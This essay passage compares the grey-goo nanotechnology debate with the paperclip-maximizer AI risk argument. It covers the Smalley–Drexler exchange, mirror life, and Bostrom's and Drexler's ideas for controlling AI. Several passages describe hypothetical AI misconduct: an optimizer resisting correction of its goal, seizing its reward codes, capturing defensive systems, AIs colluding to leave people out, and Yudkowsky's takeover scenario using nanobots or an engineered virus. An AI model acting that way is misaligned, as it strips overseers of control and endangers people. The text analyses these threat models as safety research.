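If a defender takes 10 seconds to find and disable a replicator that needs 100 seconds to copy itself, the defenders need only a tenth of the replicators' mass. In another example, 100 billion robots, with a total volume of about a tenth of a cubic centimetre, patrol a human body and examine every cell once a day. A milligram of hostile machines, spread evenly through the body, would occupy one cell in a million, and the patrol would find the first in about a thousandth of a second.

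These numbers depend on the patrol being able to recognize an enemy. Freitas lists telling friend from foe among the subjects that need long research. With replicators, the defenders have to solve this problem only once for each design, because the copies are identical and stay identical however many the shield destroys. A paperclip maximizer, however, could redesign its machines after the first loss. It could also attack the shield or try to take it over. The shield might be the most useful equipment it could capture, because Freitas's design has a robot regularly visiting every plant and animal cell on Earth.

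Bill Joy, a computer scientist and critic of nanotechnology, objected to the shield for reasons that did not involve AI. Freitas and Merkle quote him as saying it would be "so outlandishly dangerous that I can't imagine we would attempt to deploy it". They answer that forbidding defences would leave attackers unopposed, which is a fair reply if attackers are likely. But a shield able to keep up with an optimizer would also have to plan, so its builders would need some reason to trust it.

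### Factories that can't run wild

"Safe Exponential Manufacturing", a paper that Drexler and Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology published in June 2004, proposes not building free-living replicators, mainly because nobody needs them. As the Foresight Institute's *Drexler Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004) explains, Drexler's first proposals were modelled on biology, in which a cell carries everything it needs to make another cell. His later designs are modelled on a factory. Tiny tools stay fixed in place and each does one job, like the robots on an assembly line. They make small blocks, which larger tools join into bigger ones, and so on up to a finished product. If each stage doubles the size of the parts, 30 stages lead from a nanometre to a metre.

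A tool removed from this factory would be "as inert as a light bulb pulled from its socket". The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, in a passage that Freitas and Merkle reproduce, lists five capabilities that grey goo would have to fit into one tiny package:

- moving through the environment
- a shell to keep out stray chemicals and ultraviolet light
- a full set of blueprints, with a computer to read them
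- a metabolism that turns random materials into usable ones
- the ability to build

The tools in the factory have only the last of these, so the Center sees no risk of making grey goo by accident.

The word "exponential" in the title is still accurate, because one factory can make the parts for another. If that took a day, one factory could become about a million in 20 days. But people would have to supply each new factory with power, prepared chemicals and instructions, and growth would end if they stopped. Phoenix and Drexler conclude that productive nanotechnology doesn't require machines that can move about, live off natural resources or mutate. They want the law to forbid building such machines, which would still be possible "with great difficulty and little incentive".

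Freitas and Merkle accept that free-living replicators are inefficient and unnecessary, which leaves little incentive to build them, but deny that this means nobody will. The Center itself mentions blackmailers and irresponsible hobbyists, and points to the people who release computer viruses. Freitas and Merkle favour a ban on the dangerous machines and lighter rules for the rest, much as most countries allow anyone to have highway flares but very few people to have plastic explosives. The two oppose a ban on the whole field, and quote the law professor Glenn Reynolds, who says that because of an 1875 British law against private experiments with explosives and rockets, "German missiles bombarded London rather than the other way around". That is poor evidence about bans, since the missiles came almost 70 years later and the German army paid for them. Their stronger argument is that a general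 ban would stop the careful developers first.

The 2004 design prevents accidents, but it offers little protection from an optimizer. A factory that can't forage will still build whatever its instructions describe, and those instructions could describe a machine that can forage. More probably, they would describe more factories, which is all a paperclip maximizer needs. Phoenix and Drexler don't claim that the design prevents abuse. They think weapons are the greater danger because they are easier to make than grey goo and attract more money.

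In 2000, Freitas called for a moratorium on foraging replicators but exempted software simulations, which he considered essential preparation. The exemption was sensible because a simulated replicator can't consume physical matter. The same exemption would defeat a rule about optimizers, because an optimizer is itself software.

### What only works on something with a goal

Bostrom calls attempts to limit what an AI can do "capability control". He contrasts them with "motivation selection", or shaping the AI's goals so that it has no reason to do harm. Only capability control can apply to grey goo, because a replicator has no goals to shape. An optimizer's goal makes it dangerous, but people can also try to shape that goal.

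Bostrom describes four ways to choose an AI's motives. Programmers can write the goal or rules directly, as Isaac Asimov did for the robots in his stories. They would have to know what people value and then express it in code, and both are hard. They can also have the AI carry out a procedure for finding out what people would want on reflection. A third way is to start with a mind that already has decent motives, such as a computer copy of a human brain, and make it more intelligent, hoping that the motives survive. The fourth, which Bostrom calls "domesticity", is to give the AI a goal so modest that it has no interest in most of the world, such as answering questions.

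Domesticity resembles a copy counter in that it limits what an AI tries to achieve, much as the counter limits how many copies a replicator makes. But a modest goal doesn't guarantee modest behaviour, as with the AI whose goal was to make exactly one million paperclips. The designer also has to give the AI an incentive to limit how much it disturbs while pursuing its goal.

#### Accepting correction

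None of these methods would need to be perfect if people could change an optimizer's goal afterwards. Freitas and Merkle quote Philip K. Dick's story "Autofac" (1955), in which automatic factories keep using up the Earth's minerals after a war because the survivors cannot tell them it is over. Those factories would apparently obey if anyone could reach them, but an optimizer may receive the message and have a reason to prevent the change.

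The technology writer Kevin Kelly doubts this. He thinks engineers are very unlikely to build an AI that nobody can alter, and he can't see what an AI would gain by making itself unalterable. A paperclip maximizer would gain paperclips, because it would make fewer if someone changed its goal to making staples. But this is true only if its goal covers the whole future. A commenter on *Superintelligence 13* suggested programming an AI to stop and wait for instructions as soon as it was 99.95% sure of having improved something by 1%. If the AI cares about nothing beyond that point, it has no reason to resist what people do next. People could inspect the results and change direction before much had happened, as long as the first 1% couldn't do serious damage. The proposal also avoids the endless checking, because it specifies how sure the AI has to be. It leaves open how to train an AI to care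 only about this.

#### Making a deal

Nobody can offer grey goo anything. Bostrom, though, imagines paying an AI in secret codes. Its only final goal is to receive them, and people generate them in advance, lock them away and destroy them if the AI tries to take them. The first code gives the AI 99% of all the utility it can ever have, the second gives it 99% of what remains, and so on. Suppose that cooperating carries a 1% risk of losing each code, and that defecting carries a 2% risk of losing the next one. An AI that always cooperates has an expected utility of 0.99. An AI that defects can expect at most

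0.98 × 0.99 + 0.01 = 0.9802

even if it receives every later code for certain. Cooperation wins because nearly all the value is in the next payment, so a long-term plot has almost nothing to gain.

Bostrom sees two ways this defense could fail. The AI might come to distrust the people with the codes, who could make a mistake or lose power. If it thought that seizing the codes would cut the risk of losing them from 1% to 0.1%, it would seize them. People also might not always be able to tell whether the work they were rewarding was any good.

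People might instead try to bargain with a paperclip maximizer by offering it steel. A year of the world's steel production, just under two billion tonnes, would make about 2 × 10¹⁵ one-gram paperclips. Winning a war against humanity would give the AI all the Earth's iron, enough for 2 × 10²⁷. Suppose that losing would leave it with a single paperclip. If it values every paperclip equally, it will refuse the steel whenever its chance of winning is better than one in a trillion. If its utility is the base-10 logarithm of the number of paperclips, the steel is worth 15.3, victory 27.3 and defeat 0, so it will accept the steel unless it thinks its chance of winning is above 56%. People could bargain with the second AI for as long as they remained hard to beat. Whether a deal is possible therefore depends partly on the AI's goal, which its builders would have set long before any negotiation.

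#### Setting AI systems to check one another

Bostrom also considers what would happen if several projects succeeded at about the same time. As Shortform's *How to Control AI* summarizes it, many superintelligent AIs of similar ability might keep each other's power in check, as people do in human societies. The economist Robin Hanson thinks that we trust our neighbours because we share laws and other institutions with them, and that it matters more for AIs to keep the peace through those institutions than to have the right goals.

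This is an active shield that can plan. Unlike Freitas's robots, it could adapt to a new threat, but it fails if the AIs fail together. If three independent checkers each miss one fraud in ten, all three will miss only one in a thousand. If they are copies of one model with the same blind spot, they may all miss the same one in ten. Peace among the AIs also wouldn't guarantee people's safety, because the AIs might reach an agreement that left people out.

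### Right the first time, or not built at all

Yudkowsky expects most of these defences to fail against a sufficiently clever AI because, if it had the wrong goal, it would prevent people from correcting it. Its builders would therefore have to get the goal right the first time. Kelly, by contrast, expects people to correct an AI's mistakes as they correct those of every other technology. Both can be right about different mistakes. Engineers can learn from a bridge collapse because they survive it, but an AI failure might leave nobody able to act on the lesson.

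Drexler wrote in 1986 that we can't allow certain kinds of accidents with replicators, which is the same worry about having no second chance. In 2004 he proposed doing without the machine that could cause them. Drexler (2019) gave the same answer about AI in *Reframing Superintelligence*. He observed that studies of superintelligence usually assume a system that works like the mind of a rational agent pursuing a utility function, but he preferred to start from how people produce AI systems and what they use them for.

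In his slides for a workshop that January, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, he argues from the premise that AI systems come from research and development and perform tasks. Research and development is itself a collection of tasks, so AI systems can take it over bit by bit, and technology can then improve technology. The result is a range of services that together can do anything people want, including creating new services. On this view, no single system has to be generally intelligent, because the intelligence is in the whole collection.

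The psychiatrist Scott Alexander's *Book Review Reframing Superintelligence* gives a superintelligent Google Translate as an example of such a service. It might know hundreds of languages and manage complicated puns in all of them, but it would still be a translation app, with no goal of taking over the world or even of becoming better at translating. It corresponds to a tool in Drexler's nanofactory, which is excellent at one operation and inert by itself.

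Drexler doesn't deny that people will build agents, systems that act on their own to achieve a goal. In a passage quoted in EA Forum's *Comprehensive AI Services*, he describes them as one class of product that AI services can supply, rather than a "natural or necessary engine of progress". He has also written that the importance of concerns about agents is "assumed, not debated". But he disputes that anyone must create a powerful agent to get the benefits of superintelligence.

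The essayist Gwern Branwen had already argued, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, that people will build agent AIs anyway because they work better. A "tool" AI only gives information, and people approve and carry out every action. If an AI can take a step every second and a person needs 30 seconds to approve each one, approval makes the work take 31 times as long. Branwen's more important argument is that agents will also be more intelligent. An AI that can decide what to look at next, which experiment to try and how long to think should learn more than one that only processes what people give it.

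The case for simply not building grey goo depended on its having essentially no commercial or military value, according to the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology. That argument doesn't carry over to AI agents, which companies sold very widely in 2025 and 2026. They sold especially well for programming, where an agent can write code, run it, read the error messages and try again for hours without anyone approving the steps. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains that customers want agents and building them makes business sense.

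The record is more favourable to Drexler on intelligence. Language models acquired much of their knowledge by learning to predict text that people had written, which is closer to his picture than to an agent exploring the world. Companies then added the ability to act, but the agents they sell mostly receive a particular job, some tools and a spending limit. These are still services, and nobody has to give them a permanent goal. But a customer may well want an agent that earns money indefinitely without supervision, and that is much closer to a paperclip maximizer than a translation app is.

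Yudkowsky and Soares make a more basic objection on their website, that engineers can't choose to produce docile tools. They argue that as training makes AIs more effective, they tend to become more driven, whatever their makers intended. If so, separating the services wouldn't help, because any service with a hard enough task would become something like an agent. Alexander's translator seems safe from this, since translating a sentence doesn't require a plan for the world. Running a company does, and experiments would have to show whether training for such work also produces goals that persist after the work is done.

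People can also turn a tool into an agent without training it to be one. *Tools want to become agents* describes asking a tool AI for the best way to achieve a goal with the available resources. Those resources include the AI itself, which may be better at the job than anything else its owner has, so the best plan probably puts the AI in charge of carrying it out. The tool can recommend this without any ambitions of its own, just by answering the question correctly, and it becomes an agent if the owner takes the advice. A nanofactory could not become grey goo this way, because it gives no advice and its owner would gain nothing from the conversion.

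A workable version of the 2004 rule would have to forbid only agents with open-ended goals, and it would be much harder to enforce than the original. An inspector can take a nanomachine apart to see whether it has a shell, a metabolism and a way to move, but for an AI agent the inspector would need to know whether it will stop when its owner considers the job finished.

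## Why did grey goo lose its credibility?

By 2004, scientists and nanotechnology's own supporters had been attacking the idea of grey goo for four years, though their reasons didn't always agree. Some thought the machines were impossible. Others thought they were possible but pointless, or complained mainly that the story was hurting the field's reputation. When Phoenix and Drexler argued that year that the law should forbid foraging replicators, many people concluded, only partly correctly, that Drexler no longer believed in grey goo.

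### From Omni to Wired

*Engines of Creation* mentions grey goo in only two paragraphs and a note. In November 1986 the magazine Omni introduced the idea to a mass readership, but for years afterwards it interested mainly enthusiasts. The science writer Philip Ball thinks it didn't really reach the public until 2000, when Bill Joy wrote about it.

Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, had read and enjoyed Drexler's book in the 1980s. Physicists then persuaded him that nanotechnology might not work, or at least not soon. In the summer of 1999, the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that circuits made of single molecules had become practical. Joy reread the book and found Drexler's safeguards naive. His essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", in Wired (2000), quotes most of the grey goo passage and adds that such an ending "could stem from a simple laboratory accident".

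Joy thought the breakthrough that would make assemblers possible was quite likely within 20 years, but the 20 years have passed without it. He based his prediction on progress in molecular electronics, which was poor evidence that assemblers were near because a molecule that works as a switch doesn't gather raw materials or build anything.

Joy argued more broadly that nanotechnology, genetic engineering and robotics share a danger that earlier weapons lacked, because their products can copy themselves, while a bomb explodes only once. He called for "relinquishment", or giving up research on self-replicating technologies. Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, answered that these developments were inevitable and that ethical guidelines and responsible oversight were the better course. According to Ball, some environmental groups later made a similar call for a moratorium on nanotechnology.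 By then the term "nanotechnology" covered sun creams and stain-resistant trousers as well as assemblers, so a moratorium would have stopped many people who had no interest in replicators.

In May 2000, a month after Joy's essay, Finney ended his criticism of Freitas's calculations by saying he suspected that the Foresight Institute had taken a "political decision" some years earlier to play the danger down, and that Freitas's paper seemed to follow the same line. Finney offered no evidence of how the institute had reached its position, and it would have behaved the same way if it honestly thought the danger was small. Drexler had also described factories instead of free-living replicators in *Nanosystems* in 1992, long before Joy made grey goo a public embarrassment. Still, Finney had noticed a real conflict of interest, since the organization promoting the technology was also a main source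 of reassurance about it.

### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering the cage-shaped carbon molecules called fullerenes, had a different interest to protect. He was a leading advocate of the National Nanotechnology Initiative, the US government's research programme. Foresight Institute's *Richard Smalley derides concept of nanobots* reproduces a statement he wrote for a government report. He called self-replicating nanobots "an impossible, childish fantasy", asked readers not to let this nightmare scare them away from nanotechnology, and urged that the Initiative go forward.

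He gave his chemical reasons in September 2001, in Scientific American's *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*. He had two objections to a machine that builds things by placing atoms:

- **Fat fingers.** The bonds around an atom depend on the exact positions of all its neighbours, so an arm that inserts one atom must also control the others nearby. Smalley put the number involved in an ordinary reaction at five to 15, in a space about a nanometre across. If each needs its own arm, the arms won't fit, because they are made of atoms too.
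- **Sticky fingers.** To carry an atom, the arm has to hold it, which means bonding to it. It will then often be unable to let go in the right place.

Finney, who sent long excerpts from the article to a mailing list, found little in it that was new to anyone familiar with Smalley's earlier criticisms. Smalley's imaginary robot placed up to a billion atoms a second, about a thousand times as many as the arm in Drexler's design.

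Freitas and Merkle replied that many reactions involve only two reactants. A chemist can fix one to a surface and bring up the other on a single tip. Hyojune Lee and Wilson Ho had already done this with a scanning tunnelling microscope, an instrument whose needle-like tip can move individual atoms and molecules. Some reactions will fail because the new piece sticks to the tip, but a designer can look for others in which the surface holds the piece more strongly than the tip does.

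Their best counterexample was the ribosome, the molecular machine that makes proteins in every living cell. It joins amino acids one at a time in the order that a genetic message specifies. Smalley had called the "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers" problems fundamental and unavoidable, but the ribosome shows that they don't prevent all programmed construction from molecules. It doesn't show that a dry, stiff arm could build diamond, because a ribosome makes only chains, works in water and leaves the chain to fold by itself.

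### What did the exchange settle?

Drexler and Smalley argued directly in letters that Baum (2003) introduced in *Nanotechnology*, a piece for Chemical & Engineering News. Drexler complained that Smalley had attacked a straw man. He said he had never proposed fingers for individual atoms, only machines that bring reactive molecules together in the right positions, and he pointed out that enzymes and ribosomes don't need such fingers either.

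Smalley accepted Drexler's comparison with enzymes but argued that it limited what Drexler's machines could make. Known enzymes work in water, so a machine that relied on them could make only what is stable in water. Biology can't make steel or a crystal of silicon. If Drexler had in mind something that was as selective as an enzyme but worked without water, it would belong to an area of chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries", and Smalley asked him to explain it.

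Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and positioning devices would keep molecules apart until they reached the place where they were meant to react, which would prevent most unwanted reactions. By his calculations, well-chosen reactions could run a million times a second with the reliability of a computer's switches. Smalley replied that pushing two molecules together will produce a reaction, but usually the wrong one, and he expected the list of reactions that could work this way to be "very, very short".

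The letters are bad-tempered, but they narrowed the dispute. Both men rejected the idea of fingers that assemble things atom by atom, and both accepted that cells contain working molecular machines. The remaining question was how many useful reactions a machine can control by position alone, and how reliably. They could not settle this by letter, and Drexler's published designs made it hard to test. Steven Edwards complained in *The Nanotech Pioneers* (2006) that *Nanosystems* describes an arm of four million atoms without saying which atoms they are.

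Reliability matters so much because errors add up. The smallest replicator Freitas considered has about 70 million atoms. If the machine building it misplaces one atom in a million, each copy has about 70 mistakes. If it misplaces one in a billion, about 93% of copies have none. A replicator could survive some mistakes, but the difference between those two error rates might determine whether the copies work.

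On 3 December 2003, two days after the magazine published the letters, a new US law ordered a study of whether molecular self-assembly could work as a manufacturing method. The study committee also took up the more ambitious question of whether complex systems could be built with molecular precision. The National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006) describes proposals like Drexler's as consistent with accepted science but short of experimental demonstrations, and outside the mainstream of both science and engineering. The reactions such systems could eventually carry out, along with their speed, error rates and efficiency, "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". The committee endorsed neither Smalley's "never" nor Drexler's confidence, and wanted funding to go to researchers who could link the theory to experiments.

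The advocates' forecasts have since done badly. Freitas and Merkle noted that 45 years separated the first hand-operated artificial replicator, a set of blocks from 1957, from the first fully automatic one, made of Lego in 2002. Scientists had assembled a living amoeba from the parts of others in 1970 and 1974, and adding 45 years to those dates suggested that a molecular assembler or nanofactory would arrive between 2015 and 2019. The analogy was loose, and Freitas and Merkle warned that the schedule depended heavily on money, which never came on the scale they hoped for. The missed date is therefore better evidence that assemblers are hard to build and that few people wanted to pay for them than that they are impossible.

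Smalley also conceded that a nanobot could be a "water-based life-form", though one with a long list of vulnerabilities and limitations. He could hardly deny this, since bacteria are water-based replicators, but the concession got less attention than his "never". His argument against Drexler's dry machine left open whether people could make a dangerous replicator out of wet chemistry.

### A novel and a prince

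In Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* (2002), swarms of tiny, flying, evolving robots infect people and cause them to melt, according to University of Toronto Magazine's summary. The public could picture this more easily than reaction rates. Early in 2003, the Canadian campaign group ETC published *The Big Down*, a long attack on nanotechnology. The science journalist Roger Highfield wrote in the Spectator that year that the popular press became excited only when such warnings reached Prince Charles.

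According to Times Higher Education's *IoP invites prince to meet 'grey-goo' experts* (2003), the prince had reportedly asked to meet scientists from the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, to discuss the "enormous environmental and social risks" of nanotechnology. He worried that governments were funding the field generously but might not be regulating it adequately. Headlines said he feared a grey goo nightmare. The government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering for a report. Ball's *Nanotechnology in fact and fiction* adds that the science minister admitted his own worries centred on grey goo.

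A year later, the Prince of Wales wrote in *An article by HRH The Prince of Wales on nanotechnology* that he had never used the expression "grey goo" and didn't believe that tiny robots would devour the planet. He wanted to know who would own the technology, who would bear the risks, and why only an estimated 5% of the European Union's nanotechnology research money went to environmental, social and ethical questions.

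In November 2003 the Royal Society's *Nanotechnology offers benefits but risks must be assessed* reported on a workshop for the inquiry. Many participants thought self-replicating nanorobots were probably physically impossible, while some wanted more research on whether nanotubes and other very small particles might harm health. The final report of 29 July 2004 concluded that self-replicating machines were too far in the future to concern regulators. This is a weaker claim than impossibility, and it would be sound even if Smalley was wrong about the chemistry.

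### Drexler's retreat

Seven weeks earlier, the Institute of Physics had announced Phoenix and Drexler's paper under the headline *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004). The myth was that molecular manufacturing needs dangerous self-copying machines. But the press release also describes runaway replicators as "theoretically possible according to the laws of physics". Drexler told the journal *Nature* that month that he wished he had never used the term "grey goo".

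In his article for Times Higher Education on 18 June, Drexler called the scenario "an obsolete distraction" because nobody had an incentive to build a runaway replicator. He still thought he had been right to mention the dangers in 1986, because he had feared that readers excited by the benefits would overlook the risks. But he would have chosen a less catchy name, such as "deliberately engineered dangerous self-replication", and started describing desktop factories sooner, so that people might have pictured a bulky machine with a fan and small rubber feet.

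In 1986 Drexler warned about accidents, but by 2004 he had changed his mind and wrote that they weren't the chief danger. His view of the physics stayed the same, and he complained that researchers trying to distance themselves from grey goo had made "false scientific denials" of the original ideas. Newspapers had trouble describing his position, which was neither for nor against nanotechnology. He quoted one report that had him saying there was nothing to fear from nanotechnology and, two sentences later, that it might produce powerful weapons.

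### Four complaints

Smalley claimed that replicators are impossible, and Drexler claimed that they are unnecessary. Both claims made grey goo look foolish, and people often repeat them together even though they rest on opposite assumptions. Drexler thought nobody would need replicators because nanofactories would work better, but if Smalley was right about the chemistry, the nanofactories wouldn't work either.

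Some evidence supports the claim of impossibility, but less than Smalley's tone suggested. The physicist Richard Jones gave a more careful version in August 2004, in Physics World's *The future of nanotechnology*. He didn't think Drexler's machines broke any physical law, but he thought their supporters underestimated the shaking and sticking that affect anything so small. Cells have evolved to use these effects, which rigid machines would have to overcome. To make grey goo, engineers would have to design something better adapted to the Earth than life is, and Jones thought that was unrealistic for at least 20 years. This is good evidence that Drexler had underestimated the difficulty, even without proof that grey goo is impossible.

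The engineering argument that replicators are unnecessary rests on designs on paper, and nobody has built a nanofactory to compare with a replicator. The argument seems right about what a manufacturer would want, but it doesn't address people who want a weapon.

The complaint that grey goo frightened the public and endangered research has the weakest support, although it may have done the most damage to the idea. Smalley's evidence included essays on "Why I Am a Nanogeek" by pupils at schools where he was to speak. Almost half of the 30 best essays assumed that self-replicating nanobots could exist, and most of the writers feared a future in which they spread. "You and people around you have scared our children," he told Drexler. Thirty selected essays by young enthusiasts are a poor guide to public opinion. The Royal Society's research, which the prince cited, found that only 29% of people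 in Britain recognized the word "nanotechnology", and that those who did were generally positive. Some people did call for a moratorium, but the American law of December 2003 authorized about $3.7 billion for nanotechnology over four years. Even if grey goo had hurt funding, that would not show the idea was false. Fear of the public's reaction also gave scientists a reason to want grey goo discredited, so their arguments against it need more careful checking.

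There is better evidence that grey goo distracted people from more likely dangers, at least from the possible harm of tiny particles. Newspapers turned the prince's questions about regulation into headlines about robots, while researchers had practical reasons to study nanotubes, whose shape resembles that of asbestos fibres. In 2008 the toxicologist Craig Poland and colleagues found that long carbon nanotubes injected into the abdomens of mice caused inflammation and scarring like that from asbestos.

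The case is weaker for weapons. In the abstract that the Foresight Institute published with its press release, Phoenix and Drexler ranked weapons as a greater problem than runaway replicators. That is plausible, since armies buy weapons. But the weapons they had in mind would be products of molecular manufacturing, so anyone who dismisses grey goo because they think assemblers can't work should dismiss these weapons too.

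### Why did scientists take mirror life seriously?

Twenty years after Jones's article, another group of scientists warned about a mindless replicator that might overrun the living world, and far fewer people ridiculed the idea. Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of every such molecule. In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in the journal *Science* that nobody should make one, and published a 299-page technical report in support. One of them, the University of Minnesota biologist Kate Adamala, had been working towards a mirror cell and had stopped.

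A mirror bacterium should work internally like an ordinary one, because chemistry is practically the same in mirror image. But it would interact differently with other organisms, whose enzymes and immune receptors recognize molecules by shape. Mirror molecules may not fit them, just as a left-handed glove doesn't fit a right hand. To mount its full response to a microbe, the immune system has to cut up the microbe's proteins and display the pieces, and its enzymes can barely cut mirror proteins. The viruses that kill bacteria couldn't reproduce in a mirror cell, because the cell's machinery can't read their genes. Microscopic predators might swallow a mirror bacterium but would have trouble digesting it. The scientists therefore feared that mirror bacteria could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants, and could persist in soil and water with few natural enemies.

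Such a microbe could be dangerous even if it grew slowly. As an invented example, suppose an ordinary bacterium doubles every day and predators and viruses kill half the population every day, so its numbers stay level. A mirror bacterium that takes ten days to double but loses only 2% a day would grow by about 5% a day, or tenfold every 47 days. If food lasted, one cell would have a billion billion descendants in under two and a half years. Freitas's calculations for grey goo depended mainly on how quickly it copied itself and got rid of heat, whereas the danger from mirror life depends mainly on how few of the copies die.

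Critics have questioned several steps. They say a mirror bacterium might starve, because most of the sugars and amino acids in nature would be the wrong way round for it. The scientists replied that bacteria can live on nutrients that have no handedness, just as ordinary *E. coli* can grow on glycerol and simple salts. Some immune defences and antibiotics don't depend on handedness, so people and animals wouldn't be entirely helpless. It is uncertain how well a mirror microbe would do outdoors, and nobody can safely test this with a living one.

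Others worry about slowing research. Mirror proteins could make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Ting Zhu, a biologist whose laboratory in China makes mirror-image enzymes, argued in *Nature* in September 2025 that a mirror organism is still far beyond anyone's abilities and that broad restrictions could hold back valuable work on mirror molecules. The *Science* article put mirror bacteria at least a decade away and didn't call for a halt to making mirror molecules. It is hard to draw a line between mirror molecules and mirror organisms, because a mirror ribosome would be a very good tool for making drugs and also a large step towards a mirror cell.

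Scientists discussed that line at conferences in Paris in June 2025 and Manchester in September. A UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on creating mirror cells, but its recommendation is not binding. In January 2026 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* included mirror life among the threats in its annual Doomsday Clock statement, and noted that the international community still had no plan for dealing with it.

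Part of the reason for the better reception is scientific. Nobody had to accept a new kind of chemistry to believe that a mirror bacterium would work, because ordinary bacteria already do. Neither Smalley's objections nor Jones's argument about out-engineering evolution applies to it. Its advantage would come only from its enemies having evolved to attack molecules of the opposite hand, not from better design. Scientists can also test parts of the argument with experiments that don't require making the organism, whereas Drexler had no comparable experiment to offer in 1986. In the early 1990s, for instance, researchers injected mice with a small protein and its mirror image, and the ordinary version provoked a much stronger antibody response.

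The rest of the explanation is who gave the warnings and what they asked for. Drexler was an engineer with a sweeping vision of the future, and the chemists whose funding he seemed to threaten didn't regard him as one of them. The mirror-life group included Nobel laureates, immunologists, ecologists and people who gave up their own projects. Joy had wanted researchers to abandon whole areas of technology, whereas this group wanted them to avoid one organism that hardly anyone was trying to build. Neither difference makes the warning more likely to be true, although scientists who argue against their own research have less reason to exaggerate. A modest request is also easier to grant. Phoenix and Drexler made a similar one in 2004, when they asked governments to prohibit runaway replicators, but most of the coverage was about Drexler taking back grey goo.

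## Did the paperclip maximizer inherit grey goo's credibility problems?

Critics of the paperclip maximizer make most of the same complaints as critics of grey goo. They say it depends on impossible machines, nobody would build it, it sounds ridiculous, and it distracts people from real problems. Some also believe its author has taken it back, as many people believed Drexler had done with grey goo.

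The objection that assemblers are impossible looks the most serious, because in 2003 Bostrom expected a superintelligence to have molecular manufacturing. If assemblers can't work, we might be safe from a paperclip maximizer for the same reason we are safe from grey goo.

### Diamondoid bacteria

Yudkowsky's best-known account of how an AI might kill everyone is in "AGI Ruin", a 2022 essay on MIRI's website. The AI emails DNA sequences to companies that make proteins to order, then pays or persuades someone to mix the proteins in a beaker. The proteins form a simple nanofactory, which builds better machines. The final products are "diamondoid bacteria", which copy themselves using sunlight and the carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen in the air. They spread around the world on the wind, get into people's blood and "strike on a timer".

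These machines closely resemble Freitas's gray dust, including the switch from copying to killing that he described for a deliberate attack. In Yudkowsky's scenario, an optimizer controls a form of grey goo. He calls the scenario a lower bound on the damage a superintelligence could do, because he thinks engineers have analysed such machines well enough to know that they are possible. He thinks a superintelligence might find a better method.

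The pseudonymous physicist titotal (2023), in *“Diamondoid bacteria” nanobots*, looked into the science behind the phrase. The earliest use titotal could find was a September 2021 tweet by Yudkowsky, and titotal found none in the academic literature. But Freitas and Merkle had started a collaboration on something similar in the early 2000s. They aimed to build a nanofactory by "diamondoid mechanosynthesis", which means using a mechanical arm to press reactive molecules into place on a diamond surface.

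One of their papers examines the simplest step, putting down a single pair of carbon atoms. The tool is a small cage of carbon with two germanium atoms at its tip, which hold the pair. When the tool lowers the pair onto the diamond, the pair bonds to the surface and the energy falls by about 3 electronvolts (eV). Pulling the tool away takes about 5 eV, which an arm could supply. But the pair may come away with the tool, which is Smalley's "sticky fingers" problem, and this outcome has a lower energy than leaving the pair behind. In the simulations, the germanium tool failed four times out of five, and a silicon version failed every time. In a later, more detailed simulation, the germanium tool succeeded every time, which titotal found surprising.

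Only one team in the collaboration did experiments. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, told titotal that his group spent ten months on diamond and got only a few poor images of its surface. Without good images, nobody could tell whether a carbon pair had landed in the right place. The group moved to silicon, where it used a tip to flip a tiny mechanical switch. The collaboration had planned to finish the first three of its four stages by 2023 and to sell nanofactories by 2030, but it seems to have ended in the early 2010s without placing any carbon on diamond. Moriarty concluded that "marauding swarms of nanobots won't be with us anytime soon". At the current rate of research, titotal expects a nanofactory to take at least 60 years, if one is possible at all.

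This is good evidence that people are nowhere near building Drexler's machines. It also counts against Yudkowsky as a forecaster of nanotechnology, which he guessed in 1999 would arrive by 2010. But Yudkowsky's scenario is about what a superintelligence could build. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo made this point in reply to titotal, asking whether a million superintelligences could solve the problem in a few years. Kokotajlo put the chance of some very powerful nanofactory at about 50%, and the chance that it would be made of diamondoid at about 5%.

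Kokotajlo and titotal disagreed about whether a general-purpose diamondoid nanofactory is possible even in principle. Kokotajlo put the chance at about 80%, and titotal at 10% or less. But Yudkowsky's scenario doesn't depend on diamond, and if any material is allowed, both were about 95% confident that some self-copying machine could outdo ordinary living things, though titotal had no idea by how much. Both admitted that they were guessing. Their disagreement about laboratories matters more for the scenario. titotal expected the AIs to be stuck at a human pace, because people would have to order parts, prepare samples and find out why the last experiment failed. An automated laboratory would avoid this, but would take years to build. Kokotajlo thought that AIs with an obedient country to help them could build one within a couple of years. This disagreement depends on how many experiments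 the AIs would need, which chemistry alone can't determine.

Yudkowsky joined the discussion in November 2023, writing that he had mostly switched to the phrase "covalently bonded" bacteria because "diamondoid" made people panic about the lack of a known way to build diamond mechanically. The new phrase commits him to less, but it's vague, since covalent bonds hold together the chains in every protein.

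### A takeover with ordinary tools

Yudkowsky and Soares defend the possibility of such machines in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, a page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They begin with an existing example, algae, which are solar-powered factories about a thousandth of a millimetre wide that can double their numbers in less than a day. The ribosomes inside algae will build any protein they receive instructions for. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence could use ribosomes to make better tools, then use those tools to make machines of much stronger materials. But they add that "this guess isn't critical to the argument we make in the book". The book's story of an AI takeover deliberately leaves out any general ability to build things atom by atom. Its AI, called Sable, spreads an engineered virus instead.

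Without a replicator, there is no grey goo scenario, but a paperclip maximizer without nanotechnology is still a planner with a bad goal and many other tools.

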